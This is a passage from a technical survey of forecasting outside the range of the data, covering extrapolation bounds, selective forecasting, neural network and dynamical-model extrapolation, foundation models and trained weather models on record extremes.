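$$\max_i\,\big[f(x_i) + m\,(q - x_i)\big] \;\leq\; f(q) \;\leq\; \min_i\,\big[f(x_i) + M\,(q - x_i)\big]$$

Each stored state gives a range of possible values at the query, and the bounds enclose only the values that all the ranges share. The two bounds coincide at a stored state. Beyond the edge of the data, the gap between them grows by $M - m$ for each unit of distance.

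Suppose successors rise with slope 1.1 up to a state of 8 and with slope 0.5 from 8 to 10, so that the successor of 10 is 9.8. The bounds at 15 are then 9.8 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.3 and 9.8 + 1.1 × 5 = 15.3, and at 20 they are 14.8 and 20.8. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that the midpoint, which is 13.8 at 15, minimises the worst-case mean squared error among the rules the assumption allows.

In the original running example, every recorded slope is 1.1, so at 15 the upper and lower bounds are both 16.5 and show no uncertainty. If a spillway held the successor at 11, it would fall outside the bounds, because the record contains no slope of zero. The width of the bounds depends on how much the slope varied in the past, so a record with little variation can make them too narrow.

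Applying the assumption to curvature gives bounds that widen with the square of the distance. Both versions need estimates of slopes or higher derivatives, which are hard to get from noisy data. Pfister and Bühlmann's software estimates them from the output of any fitted model, using a random forest to choose nearby points. With several variables, the software estimates only slopes.

One method forms prediction intervals from the lower bound for a low quantile of the outcome and the upper bound for a high quantile. It also divides the gap between the bounds for the expected outcome by the standard deviation of the residuals. A ratio above 1 means that uncertainty from extrapolation exceeds the noise.

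This score can accept distant queries that a plain distance check would reject. For example, if the outcome depends only on temperature, an unfamiliar humidity does not widen the bounds. In simulations where half of the test points lay outside the support, the new score could accept about 75% of points before the error rose sharply, compared with about 50% for ordinary distance. These simulations favour the method because their rules were designed to satisfy the slope assumption.

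Pfister and Bühlmann also tested 80% intervals on real data, predicting a tree's leaf mass from its crown area and an abalone's age from its size and weight. They split each data set into eight ranges of crown area or shell length and withheld one range at a time. They compared quantile forests and quantile neural networks, each with and without a conformal correction.

With random splits, all the standard intervals had good hit rates. When a whole range was missing from the training data, the standard intervals, including the conformal versions, fell short in some cases. The extrapolation-aware intervals avoided these shortfalls but were somewhat too wide. The tests used static relations rather than time series, but they show that a good hit rate on random splits is little evidence of a good hit rate on a missing range.

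### Choosing which forecasts to issue

Selective forecasting gives each forecast a risk score and withholds those with the highest scores. The acceptance rate is the share of forecasts that the system issues. Plotting the average error of the issued forecasts against this rate shows whether the score works.

If four forecasts have errors of 1, 1, 2 and 8, their average error is 3. With a perfect uncertainty score, the last forecast is withheld first, which lowers the average error to 1.3 at an acceptance rate of 75%. If the score leads to one of the best forecasts being withheld instead, the average rises to 3.7. Random withholding leaves the error unchanged on average, so a useful score must give a curve of error against acceptance rate that lies below that level. The best possible curve comes from ranking forecasts by their actual errors, which are known only afterwards.

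Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horion Time series Forecasting*, derive the best rules for forecasts of several steps, given a minimum acceptance rate. If the system must issue or withhold the whole forecast, it should add up the expected squared errors of all steps and withhold the forecast when the sum exceeds a threshold. If it may stop early, it should choose the final step $e$ that minimises

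$$\sum_{t=1}^{e} \rho_t - \gamma e$$

where $\rho_t$ is the expected squared error at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a reward for each issued step, set to meet the acceptance rate. With expected squared errors of 1, 2, 4 and 7 and a reward of 5, the system issues three steps. A still more flexible rule may also skip the first steps. Traffic just after a crash, for instance, may be harder to predict than traffic an hour later.

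In practice, a neural network estimates $\rho_t$ along with the forecast. Stradiotti and colleagues tested acceptance rates from 70% to 95% on 24 datasets. Their rule for whole forecasts had a lower error than all three other methods on 22 of them. On average, its error was 14% lower than with conformal or quantile interval width as the score, and 19% lower than with a method that measures how much forecasts vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off. Stopping early reduced the error by another 7%, and skipping the first steps by a further 2%.

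Stradiotti and colleagues divided the series at random into training, calibration and test sets, so their tests did not withhold any region of inputs. Their theory also assumes exchangeable series. They describe their method as a response to ambiguity, where the outcome is uncertain even for familiar inputs, and leave the rejection of novel inputs to future work.

In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) predict the risk of a large error before the forecaster runs. They record the forecaster's errors at many past times and rank each error within its own series. A second model, the metamodel, then learns to predict this rank from features of the recent window, such as its trend and variability.

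The metamodel was trained on one collection of economic, business and other series, then adapted to a second collection using its earlier data and tested on its later data. The table gives the average percentage-type error for one of the two neural forecasters when the target is to withhold 40% of forecasts.

| Test data | Issue all | Withhold by interval width | Withhold by variability of recent errors | Metamodel | Perfect ranking |
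|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism, monthly | 0.288 | 0.325 | 0.228 | 0.215 | 0.172 |
| Tourism, quarterly | 0.272 | 0.259 | 0.236 | 0.180 | 0.144 |
| M1, quarterly | 0.143 | 0.131 | 0.084 | 0.042 | 0.033 |

On the monthly tourism data, withholding the forecasts with the widest intervals raised the error of the remaining forecasts. Intervals may still be wide after a difficult period has ended, and they may be narrow before a change.

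Unlike a random split, this test includes a shift between collections, but it does not show how the metamodel handles windows outside its training data. The metamodel ranked the forecasts less accurately without adaptation. It also predicts ranks within a series, so it cannot indicate that every forecast for a series is bad.

### When a threshold meets new data

A system that must issue 80% of its forecasts will issue 80% even if every query moves outside the data. A fixed threshold avoids this, but after a shift it may accept far more or far fewer forecasts than intended.

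*Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting* (Xie and Alsinglawi, 2026) compares two risk scores on seven datasets with four forecasting models. One score measures how plausible a forecast looks as a whole, and the other measures whether its variables move together as they did in training. The paper sets thresholds on validation data for acceptance rates of 50%, 70% and 90%, then applies them to later test data.

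In 6 of the 168 combinations, three for each score, the threshold accepted no test forecasts. In one case, the thresholds for all three rates gave exactly the same error as issuing every forecast, so they probably accepted them all. The joint-movement score often helped. On weather data with one model, using it with a target of issuing half the forecasts reduced the squared error from 0.169 to 0.144, whereas the plausibility score raised it to 0.179.

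Neither kind of score suits a memory-based forecaster far from its data, because an average of past outcomes tends to look plausible. The joint-movement score is a weighted sum of squared differences between variables, with no negative weights, so an average of past outcomes cannot score higher than the highest-scoring of those outcomes.

### An ordered procedure

These methods catch different failures, and their order matters. An interval contains the true value at its stated rate only if the query resembles the calibration data and follows the same rule, so a user should check those conditions before relying on the interval.

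1. Check the support. Measure the distance to the nearest stored states and count the states within a fixed threshold, using both the forecaster's own distance and the raw variables. This catches queries beyond the data and in gaps inside them. In a rollout, stop where recorded successors move outward and held-out forecasts err inward, which catches a system that is about to leave the data.
2. Check recent errors. Compare recent outcomes with forecasts from older transitions at well-covered states. Persistent differences catch a changed rule, which the first step cannot detect.
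3. Compute the interval. Scale it by distance, and calibrate it on held-out blocks whose distances to the remaining data resemble those of real queries. A wide interval catches noise and similar pasts with different futures.
4. Issue the forecast with its interval if it passes both checks and the interval is narrow enough for the decision at hand. Otherwise, use a fallback suited to the failure, or withhold the forecast.

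If the query lacks support, the system could fall back on a physical model, or on slope bounds with their assumption stated. After a change of rule, it could forecast from recent transitions only, or forecast no change. If only the later steps have wide intervals, it can issue the earlier ones. It should withhold the forecast if no fallback has performed acceptably under similar conditions.

In the running example, with a maximum distance of 1, the procedure issues a forecast of 5.5 for a query of 5. A query of 15 fails the first step because its nearest stored state is 5 away. If someone closes the valve, a query of 5 still passes the first step and fails the second only after enough bad forecasts.

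### Testing by withholding regions and periods

A random test set cannot show whether this procedure works, because it contains few of the queries that the procedure should catch. A better test is to remove a whole region of the data, such as the hottest tenth of days, recompute every threshold, interval and slope from what remains, and then run the procedure on the removed cases. The removed region can be in the middle of the range, to test gaps, or at one extreme, to test extrapolation.

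If we remove states 8, 9 and 10 from the running example and average three neighbours, then with leave-one-out scores and a miss rate of 20%, the distance-scaled interval has a half-width of 1.1 times the average distance to those neighbours.

| Removed state | Distance to nearest stored state | Forecast | True successor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 6.6 | 8.8 | issue 6.6 ± 2.2 |
| 9 | 2 | 6.6 | 9.9 | withhold |
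| 10 | 3 | 6.6 | 11 | withhold |

The procedure withholds the two worst forecasts, and its interval for the third barely includes the true successor. An interval based only on the spread of the neighbours would have been 6.6 ± 1.1 in all three cases and would have excluded the true successor each time.

To test the second step, a user can cut off the catalogue before a known change, such as the end of a currency peg, then feed in the later outcomes one at a time and count the bad forecasts issued before the error check triggers. The catalogue, the thresholds and the scaling of the variables must use only data from before the change.

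For each region and period, the user should record the acceptance rate, the hit rate and error of the issued forecasts, the error of the fallback, and the error that the withheld forecasts would have had. The same figures for ordinary queries show what the user loses by withholding forecasts. If the procedure withholds half of the ordinary forecasts, and those forecasts would have had small errors, the thresholds are too strict.

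## How learned global models behave beyond their data

A memory-based forecaster that withholds a forecast because it has too few similar cases could pass the query to a global model instead. But no data constrain the global model outside the record, so its forecasts there depend on its functional form and on which function training selected from the many that fit the data.

### Straight lines beyond the data

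Many neural networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Such a network divides the state space into regions and applies a different linear formula in each. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examines how these networks behave outside the range of their training data.

Their main theorem follows a query outwards from the origin in a fixed direction $v$. If $f$ is a trained network with two layers, $t$ is the distance travelled and $h$ is any further step, then

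$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \;\to\; \beta_v\,h \qquad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

Far from the data, the forecast becomes nearly linear along any direction $v$ from the origin. Its slope approaches a limit $\beta_v$, which depends on the direction and the training data, and the difference shrinks roughly as $1/t$ with distance $t$ from the origin. The proof applies to an idealised network that is infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps, which makes training equivalent to kernel regression. The kernel grows with distance from the origin, so the forecast does not return to zero as it does with a Gaussian kernel.

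Any ReLU network must become linear at some distance, because it has finitely many linear regions. Xu and colleagues found that this happens almost immediately outside the training range. When they fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions there, $R^2$ was always above 0.99, for networks of different depths and widths.

A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate well only if the true function is nearly linear along each direction from the origin. In the experiments, networks failed on quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. They did well on linear functions and, with suitable training settings, on the sum of the variables' absolute values, which is also linear along each direction from the origin.

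Even when the target is linear, the training data must cover every direction from the origin for a model to extrapolate well. Errors were much larger when the training data held one variable constant or included only negative values of some variables. The valve that stayed open throughout the record is an example of a constant variable.

In the running example, all ten stored states are positive, so they cover only one of the two directions from zero. Subtracting the averages from the states and the successors gives centred states that run from −4.5 to 4.5 and cover both directions. A lemma by Xu and colleagues then guarantees that the idealised network learns the slope of 1.1 exactly. Like the locally linear operator's prediction, the network's prediction at 15 is correct if growth continues and too high if a spillway stops it.

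Networks with other activations extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target function. Quadratic activations worked for a quadratic target in two-layer networks but not in four-layer ones, because the extra layers produce higher powers. Users can get a similar benefit by changing the inputs. For example, if successors grow with the square of the state, supplying the squared state makes the relation linear.

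Xu and colleagues use the same idea to explain why some graph networks can find shortest paths in graphs larger than those they trained on. If the network's structure takes the minimum over possible routes, the trained parts need to learn only linear steps.

### What smooth activations change

The theorem covers only ReLU networks, but many recent networks use smooth activations. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on $x^2$ for inputs between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that range.

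| Activation | Behaviour outside the training range |
|---|---|
| ReLU | continues along the last slope, roughly $6x - 9$ on the right, which gives 27 at 6 (true value 36) |
| Sigmoid | levels off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other |
| GELU | grows almost linearly on both sides, to about 1,100 at 200 and 1,180 at −200 (true value 40,000) |

Of 15 trained GELU networks, 14 kept growing on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows linearly for large positive inputs and returns almost zero for large negative ones. A trained network usually contains some units that grow in one direction and some that grow in the other. Two opposite units add up to $x\,\mathrm{erf}(x/\sqrt{2})$, where erf is the error function, and this sum approaches $|x|$ on both sides.

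These tests use networks with only one input and one hidden layer, and networks with many inputs can behave differently. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments by Kang and colleagues on eight datasets, in which networks' predictions moved towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the one that minimises average training loss. For squared error, that is the mean of the training outcomes, which is 6.05 in the running example and matches the forecast from an infinitely wide kernel. Such a forecast may be as wrong as one from a line that keeps rising or falling beyond the data, but it looks more plausible.

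Rocha and colleagues argue that a network extrapolates correctly only if it can represent the true rule and the data determine which rule that is. For example, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth exactly, but training it on three teeth doesn't teach it the other 47.

### Right farther out, and wrong without limit

A straight-line forecast can stay correct at any distance from the data, but an average of past outcomes cannot if the successors keep rising. In the running example, the line gives 110 for a query of 100, and the three-neighbour average gives 9.9. If growth continues, the line is exactly right and the average is 100.1 too low. If the spillway holds the successor at 11, the line is 99 too high and the average is only 1.1 too low.

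The average's error can thus grow without limit only if the system itself has no limits, while the line's error can do so even if the system stays within a narrow range. Many real systems are limited, for example by the food available to a population or the capacity of a turbine. A user who knows the limit can cap a global model's forecast there, but large errors are still possible below the cap.

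### Long-run behaviour missing from the record

Some systems can settle into more than one long-run behaviour. A shallow lake, for example, may stay clear or murky depending on its starting state. Each behaviour has its own attractor, and the starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction. A system with several attractors is called multistable.

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, ask whether a model can learn about a basin that its training data never visited. Dynamical systems reconstruction aims to reproduce a system's long-run behaviour as well as its next few steps. Ordinary forecast error is a poor measure of this, because in a chaotic system even an almost perfect model soon departs from the observed path. Göring and colleagues therefore define two other errors over a set of starting states:

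- The *statistical error* compares how much time the system and the model spend in each part of the state space.
- The *topological error* is the share of starting states from which the model ends up with the wrong kind of long-run behaviour, or with the right kind in the wrong place.

Both errors grow in proportion to the size of any basin whose attractor the model misses. If a model is correct everywhere except in a basin that holds 40% of the starting states, its topological error is 0.4.

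Whether the data can determine the missing basin depends on what the user already knows. The SINDy method builds the rule from a list of candidate terms that the user supplies, such as $x$, $x^2$ and $xy$. Göring and colleagues prove that if the list contains the right terms, one trajectory from one basin is usually enough to determine the rule everywhere. The exceptions are trajectories on which some terms cannot be told apart. For example, on a circle where $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, $x$ and $x(x^2 + y^2)$ are always equal, so the data cannot determine which one belongs in the rule.

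Göring and colleagues prove a very different result for models flexible enough to approximate any smooth rule. For these models, infinitely many rules reproduce the observed basin perfectly but have an error of at least some fixed size in the others. As with the reservoir, the rule inside the unobserved basin could change without altering any recorded trajectory, so no amount of data from the observed basin can exclude the wrong rules.

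The theorem doesn't determine which rule a model will learn, so Göring and colleagues tested this on the Duffing oscillator. Their version behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys. They trained three common reconstruction methods 50 times each on four trajectories from one valley. The models reproduced that valley but not the other. The same architectures learned both valleys when the training data included both. SINDy found the second valley from data on the first, provided its list of candidate terms included the cubic term in the oscillator's equation.

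Another experiment started with 20 networks that already reproduced both valleys and retrained each one 20 times on data from the first valley only. The error in the first valley hardly changed, but the error in the second rose about twentyfold. Training moved the networks away from a correct solution even though that solution already fitted the training data well. This happened partly because removing the second valley's data let the parameters drift in new directions without raising the training loss much.

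A memory-based forecaster would also fail in an unrecorded valley, but it would not have the retraining problem, because adding transitions from the first valley doesn't erase those stored from the second. Distance checks also work for a global model if its user still has the training states. In the Duffing experiment, a start deep in the second valley would be far from every training state.

### Forecasting across a tipping point

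An unseen regime may also appear because the system's rule changes. At a tipping point, a small change in a control parameter, such as the inflow of nutrients to a lake, changes the kind of long-run behaviour the system shows. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) report models that forecast behaviour beyond a tipping point without data from the new regime. They call this zero-shot prediction.

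Their training data contain many versions of one system, each with a different value of the control parameter. The model for version $j$ has the parameters

$$\theta^{(j)} = \theta_c + l^{(j)}\,\theta_v$$

where all versions share $\theta_c$ and $\theta_v$, and the number $l^{(j)}$, called a feature, is specific to one version. After training, Trede and colleagues fit a simple curve to the learned features and extend it to new values of the control parameter. The method therefore still extrapolates, but along a curve for each feature instead of across the whole state space.

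Earlier models of this form often failed outside the training range, which Trede and colleagues attribute to mismatches with real systems. In many physical equations, a control parameter affects only one or two terms, whereas a flexible model lets the feature affect almost everything. The spurious effects may be small in the training range, but they grow with the feature and can produce a false tipping point. Trede and colleagues suppress them by restricting the form of $\theta_v$ and penalising its large entries.

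A single feature also ties the local slopes to the positions of the resting states, although the two may change at different rates. In the Lorenz-63 system, the slopes change in proportion to the control parameter, but the resting states move roughly with the square root of the parameter's distance from a critical value. Trede and colleagues therefore use one feature for the slopes and another for the positions, which they call *feature splitting*.

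Models that predict in discrete time steps have a further problem. Suppose a population grows continuously at a rate $p$. Over one step it grows by the factor

$$e^p = 1 + p + \tfrac{1}{2}p^2 + \ldots$$

A model whose parameters are linear in $p$ can match the first two terms but not the third. The missing term is 0.005 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.125 at $p = 0.5$. Trede and colleagues derive a range within which the leading part of this error stays below a chosen tolerance, though they do not remove the error. With a tolerance of 0.01, the model in this example would be reliable up to a $p$ of about 0.14.

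The models were trained on Lorenz-63 with parameter values at which the system settles into one of two resting states. Models with and without the penalty fitted this range about equally well. Those without it failed at the transition to chaos, near a parameter value of 24.74, while those with it reproduced the chaotic behaviour far beyond the training range.

Feature splitting helped with the Selkov system, a model of an oscillating chemical reaction. Models trained only on resting states predicted where oscillations begin and end. The published diagrams of these transitions show the best run for each method, but the median error over ten runs was also lower with feature splitting.

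The method of Trede and colleagues assumes that the control parameter enters the equations linearly, or at least in a single functional form, and that it affects few terms, though they say the method needs no strong structural assumptions. They acknowledge that real systems may break both assumptions, but the parameter enters linearly in both of their test systems. A spillway that has no effect until the water reaches it would be a harder test, because its effect does not appear in the training range.

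Their result doesn't contradict Göring and colleagues' theorem. The training data show how the rule changes with the parameter, and the assumptions exclude many ways it could change later.

### Foundation models and copying

Time-series foundation models, such as those that ECHO corrects, forecast a new series from a recent stretch of it, called the context. They are global models, but some behave like memory-based forecasters. Chronos, for example, often forecasts a chaotic system by copying an earlier part of the context.

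Zhang and Gilpin compared their explicit copying method with Chronos and five other foundation models: Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.0, Time-MoE, Moirai-2.0 and DynaMix, which is trained specifically on dynamical systems. For each of the 135 chaotic systems, every model received 512 points from each of 20 random starting positions and predicted the next 300 points, or ten Lyapunov times. The models forecast each variable separately.

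Copying had the lowest average forecast error, reproduced the attractor's shape best, and needed about a million times less computation than Chronos. TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt often settled quickly near the mean, so their forecasts lost the oscillations. Zhang and Gilpin attribute this in TimesFM and Time-MoE to training on squared error. Once the future is unpredictable, a constant forecast at the mean has half the expected squared error of an unrelated copy. Such training therefore favors flat forecasts, but the models flatten too early, while the future is still partly predictable.

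Chronos did better than copying with short contexts. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that it can continue a local trend, which helps when the context contains no good match. But Chronos could not use more than 512 points of context, while copying kept improving with longer contexts.

The ranking was less clear on four other tasks. The table gives the mean absolute error over 50 steps for copying and for the best foundation model on each task.

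| Task | Copying | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow, simulated | 0.403 | 0.382 (Moirai) |
| Heart recordings | 0.624 | 0.684 (Moirai) |
| Coupled electronic circuits, measured | 0.083 | 0.111 (Chronos) |
| Coupled oscillators, simulated | 0.004 | 0.004 (Moirai) |

The comparison covers foundation models from 2024 and 2025 but not Chronos-2, a later model that accepts longer contexts, so the ranking may not hold for newer models. The main test also favors models that copy from their context, because the context and the future come from the same attractor. Zhang and Gilpin recommend testing foundation models on regimes absent from the context, where copying can't succeed.

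### Training or lookup for language world models

Language models can also serve as world models, predicting what an agent will see next from a text description of a situation and an action. *How to Train Your World Model* (Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to build one from an agent's recorded transitions. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to predict those transitions. Retrieval leaves the parameters unchanged and adds the five most similar transitions to the model's input.

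One study compared fine-tuning and retrieval as ways to build world models, using four language models in five environments: household tasks, text adventures, online shopping, negotiation, and a word game that involves deception. An agent used each world model to compare possible actions. Fine-tuning led to higher rewards in 15 of the 20 combinations of language model and environment, while retrieval did better with all four language models in the word game. In 9 of the 20 combinations, at least one of the two methods did worse than a simpler baseline, such as using no world model.

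Ashok and colleagues also varied the number of recorded transitions from 10 to 2,560. In two of the environments, retrieval came close to its best performance with only 40 transitions, and more data helped little or even made it slightly worse. Fine-tuning achieved almost nothing with that few, but improved quickly from about 80 and kept improving as data was added. Both methods worked better when the agent had collected part of its data through exploratory actions, which suggests that variety matters as well as quantity.

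Poor matching explains some of retrieval's disadvantage. For many queries, the five retrieved transitions did not include the ones that would have helped the model most. Searching first for similar situations and then for similar actions raised the reward in the text adventures from 6.50 to 12.62. A hybrid model, fine-tuned to use retrieved transitions, did best in 17 of the 20 combinations.

The main comparison doesn't separate familiar from unfamiliar situations, so it cannot show which method fails worse outside the recorded data. Retrieval in this study is also not a pure memory-based forecaster, because the language model can still fall back on what it learned in its original training if the retrieved transitions are irrelevant.

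### Do trained weather models miss records?

Forecasting extreme weather is a demanding test for global models. Physical models solve equations of motion, which don't change when weather breaks a historical record. Trained models learn from past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physical model.

A 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang and Gilpin paper) found that three trained models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, forecast record heat, cold and wind less well than HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. The study took local records from ERA5 for 1979 to 2017 and examined forecasts of later events that broke them. The trained models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models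 have a structural limit on extrapolation. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes and challenges their study.

The main objection is that the trained models minimise squared error and so learn to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates a single outcome. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40 °C, and the record is 39 °C. The ideal mean forecast is 38 °C, which is below the record even though there is a one-in-three chance of breaking it. When the record is broken, this forecast is 2 °C too low, although it has no bias over all days. The apparent underestimate would be larger for more extreme outcomes.

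This explains why a mean forecast predicts too few records and seems to get worse as the margin by which they are broken grows. It doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors. A simulation that was equally likely to give 36, 38 or 40 °C would have a root-mean-square error of 2.6 °C on the days that reached 40 °C, compared with 2 °C for the mean forecast. HRES must have had another advantage on records, such as better information or a tendency towards stronger extremes.

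In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that HRES was above the mean of ECMWF's own ensemble in more than 80% of heat records. A random member of that ensemble should be above the mean about half the time.

Choosing cases by forecast instead of outcome avoids the selection problem. The wind test of the analog ensemble chose cases this way, so the ensemble's underestimate at high forecast winds is better evidence of a real bias.

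### Two tests with ensembles

An ensemble can assign some probability to a record-breaking value even when its mean stays below the record. Two studies, by Van Velthoven et al. and Wessel et al., compared trained ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble, the IFS, over land in 2022.

| | Van Velthoven and colleagues | Wessel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained ensembles | ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2, GenCast-mini | WeatherGen, WeatherNext 2 |
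| Events | heat, cold, wind | heat |
| Forecast length | 2 to 10 days | 12 hours to 5 days |
| Past years that set the record | 1979–2021 | 1979–2017 |
| Separate record for each | place and month | place, month and hour |
| Main reference for the true weather | ERA5 | the starting states of HRES |

Van Velthoven and colleagues also moved the threshold beyond the record. If $r$ is the record for a place and month, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that month's yearly maximum, the threshold is $u = r + ks$. They scored each forecast with

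$$\int_u^\infty \big[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\big]^2\,dz$$

where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $z$, $x$ is the outcome, and $\mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}$ is 1 if $x \le z$ and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. The average covers all cases, so it penalises both missed records and false alarms.

For two-day forecasts at the record itself, the four trained ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the IFS for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. Three of them were also better for wind, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. At ten days, their advantage for heat shrank to 2% to 10%.

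The advantage for heat grew with the threshold and was 55% to 62% for two-day forecasts at $k = 2$. Much of this gain came from fewer false alarms, because the IFS predicted such events about eight times as often as they occurred. Only 28 heat cases passed this threshold, and some probably came from the same weather event. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's full forecast distribution scored 18% worse than the IFS's. But for extreme cold, all four trained ensembles also did better than the IFS on the records that occurred.

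Wessel and colleagues found that learned models had a more consistent advantage for heat. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's forecasts of whether a record would be broken scored 24% better than those of the raw IFS, and WeatherGen's scored 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of records were above every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. Wessel and colleagues report that weather station observations confirm the results.

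They also corrected the IFS ensemble with a standard statistical method. The share of records above every ensemble member then dropped to 9–16%, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. The raw model therefore missed records largely because its ensemble was too narrow, and fixing that did not require a new weather model. The trained models still scored better over all cases, including false alarms.

The studies seem to disagree about the IFS, but they counted different records. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted far too many heat records that beat the old one by a wide margin. Wessel and colleagues counted any new record and found that 1.48 occurred for each one the IFS predicted. The time of day may also matter. Wessel and colleagues keep a separate record for each hour, so unusually warm nights count, and the IFS was less well calibrated at night.

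The choice of reference also affects how the models rank. When Van Velthoven and colleagues replaced ERA5 with the starting states of HRES, the three ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the IFS at the heat record, though most regained an advantage at higher thresholds. WeatherNext 2, fine-tuned on HRES starting states, scored 31% better on temperature overall. In a separate test of single forecasts for 2020, the same change reversed the temperature rankings, but HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records with either reference.

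According to a summary by Van Velthoven and colleagues, Biegert and colleagues recalibrated single forecasts from trained models and HRES in the same way, then compared how well each could predict extremes. The trained models' forecasts often contained more information than those from HRES. Because the recalibration used the test data, the comparison measures the information in the forecasts, not how well a forecaster could have done at the time.

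### Is a local record new to a global model?

All these studies define records locally. An afternoon at 40 °C might break the July record in London but be ordinary in Baghdad, and a record April day may be as warm as a normal day in July. A weather model is trained on all places and months together, so its training data may include many similar conditions from other places or months. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere can occur without breaking any local record.

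The same distinction applies to memory-based forecasters. Adding days from hotter places to a catalogue of July days in London raises the highest temperature the forecaster can predict and may supply useful neighbours. The forecaster would then need a way to weigh differences in altitude, soil and distance from the sea.

Whether a record-breaking day lies outside the data also depends on how much of the atmosphere the state describes. Good analogs can't be found for a whole hemisphere, so every forecast at that scale is for a new state. Over a small area, even a record-breaking day may have close matches in other places or seasons.

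These results are therefore good evidence about forecasts beyond local records, but weaker evidence about forecasts beyond the pooled training data. A stricter test would describe the conditions around each record by variables such as temperature, pressure, soil moisture and altitude, then measure the distance to the nearest training case anywhere in the world. Researchers could also retrain the models without data above a chosen temperature from any place or month, so that the withheld heat waves would be hotter than anything in the training data, not just hotter than local records.
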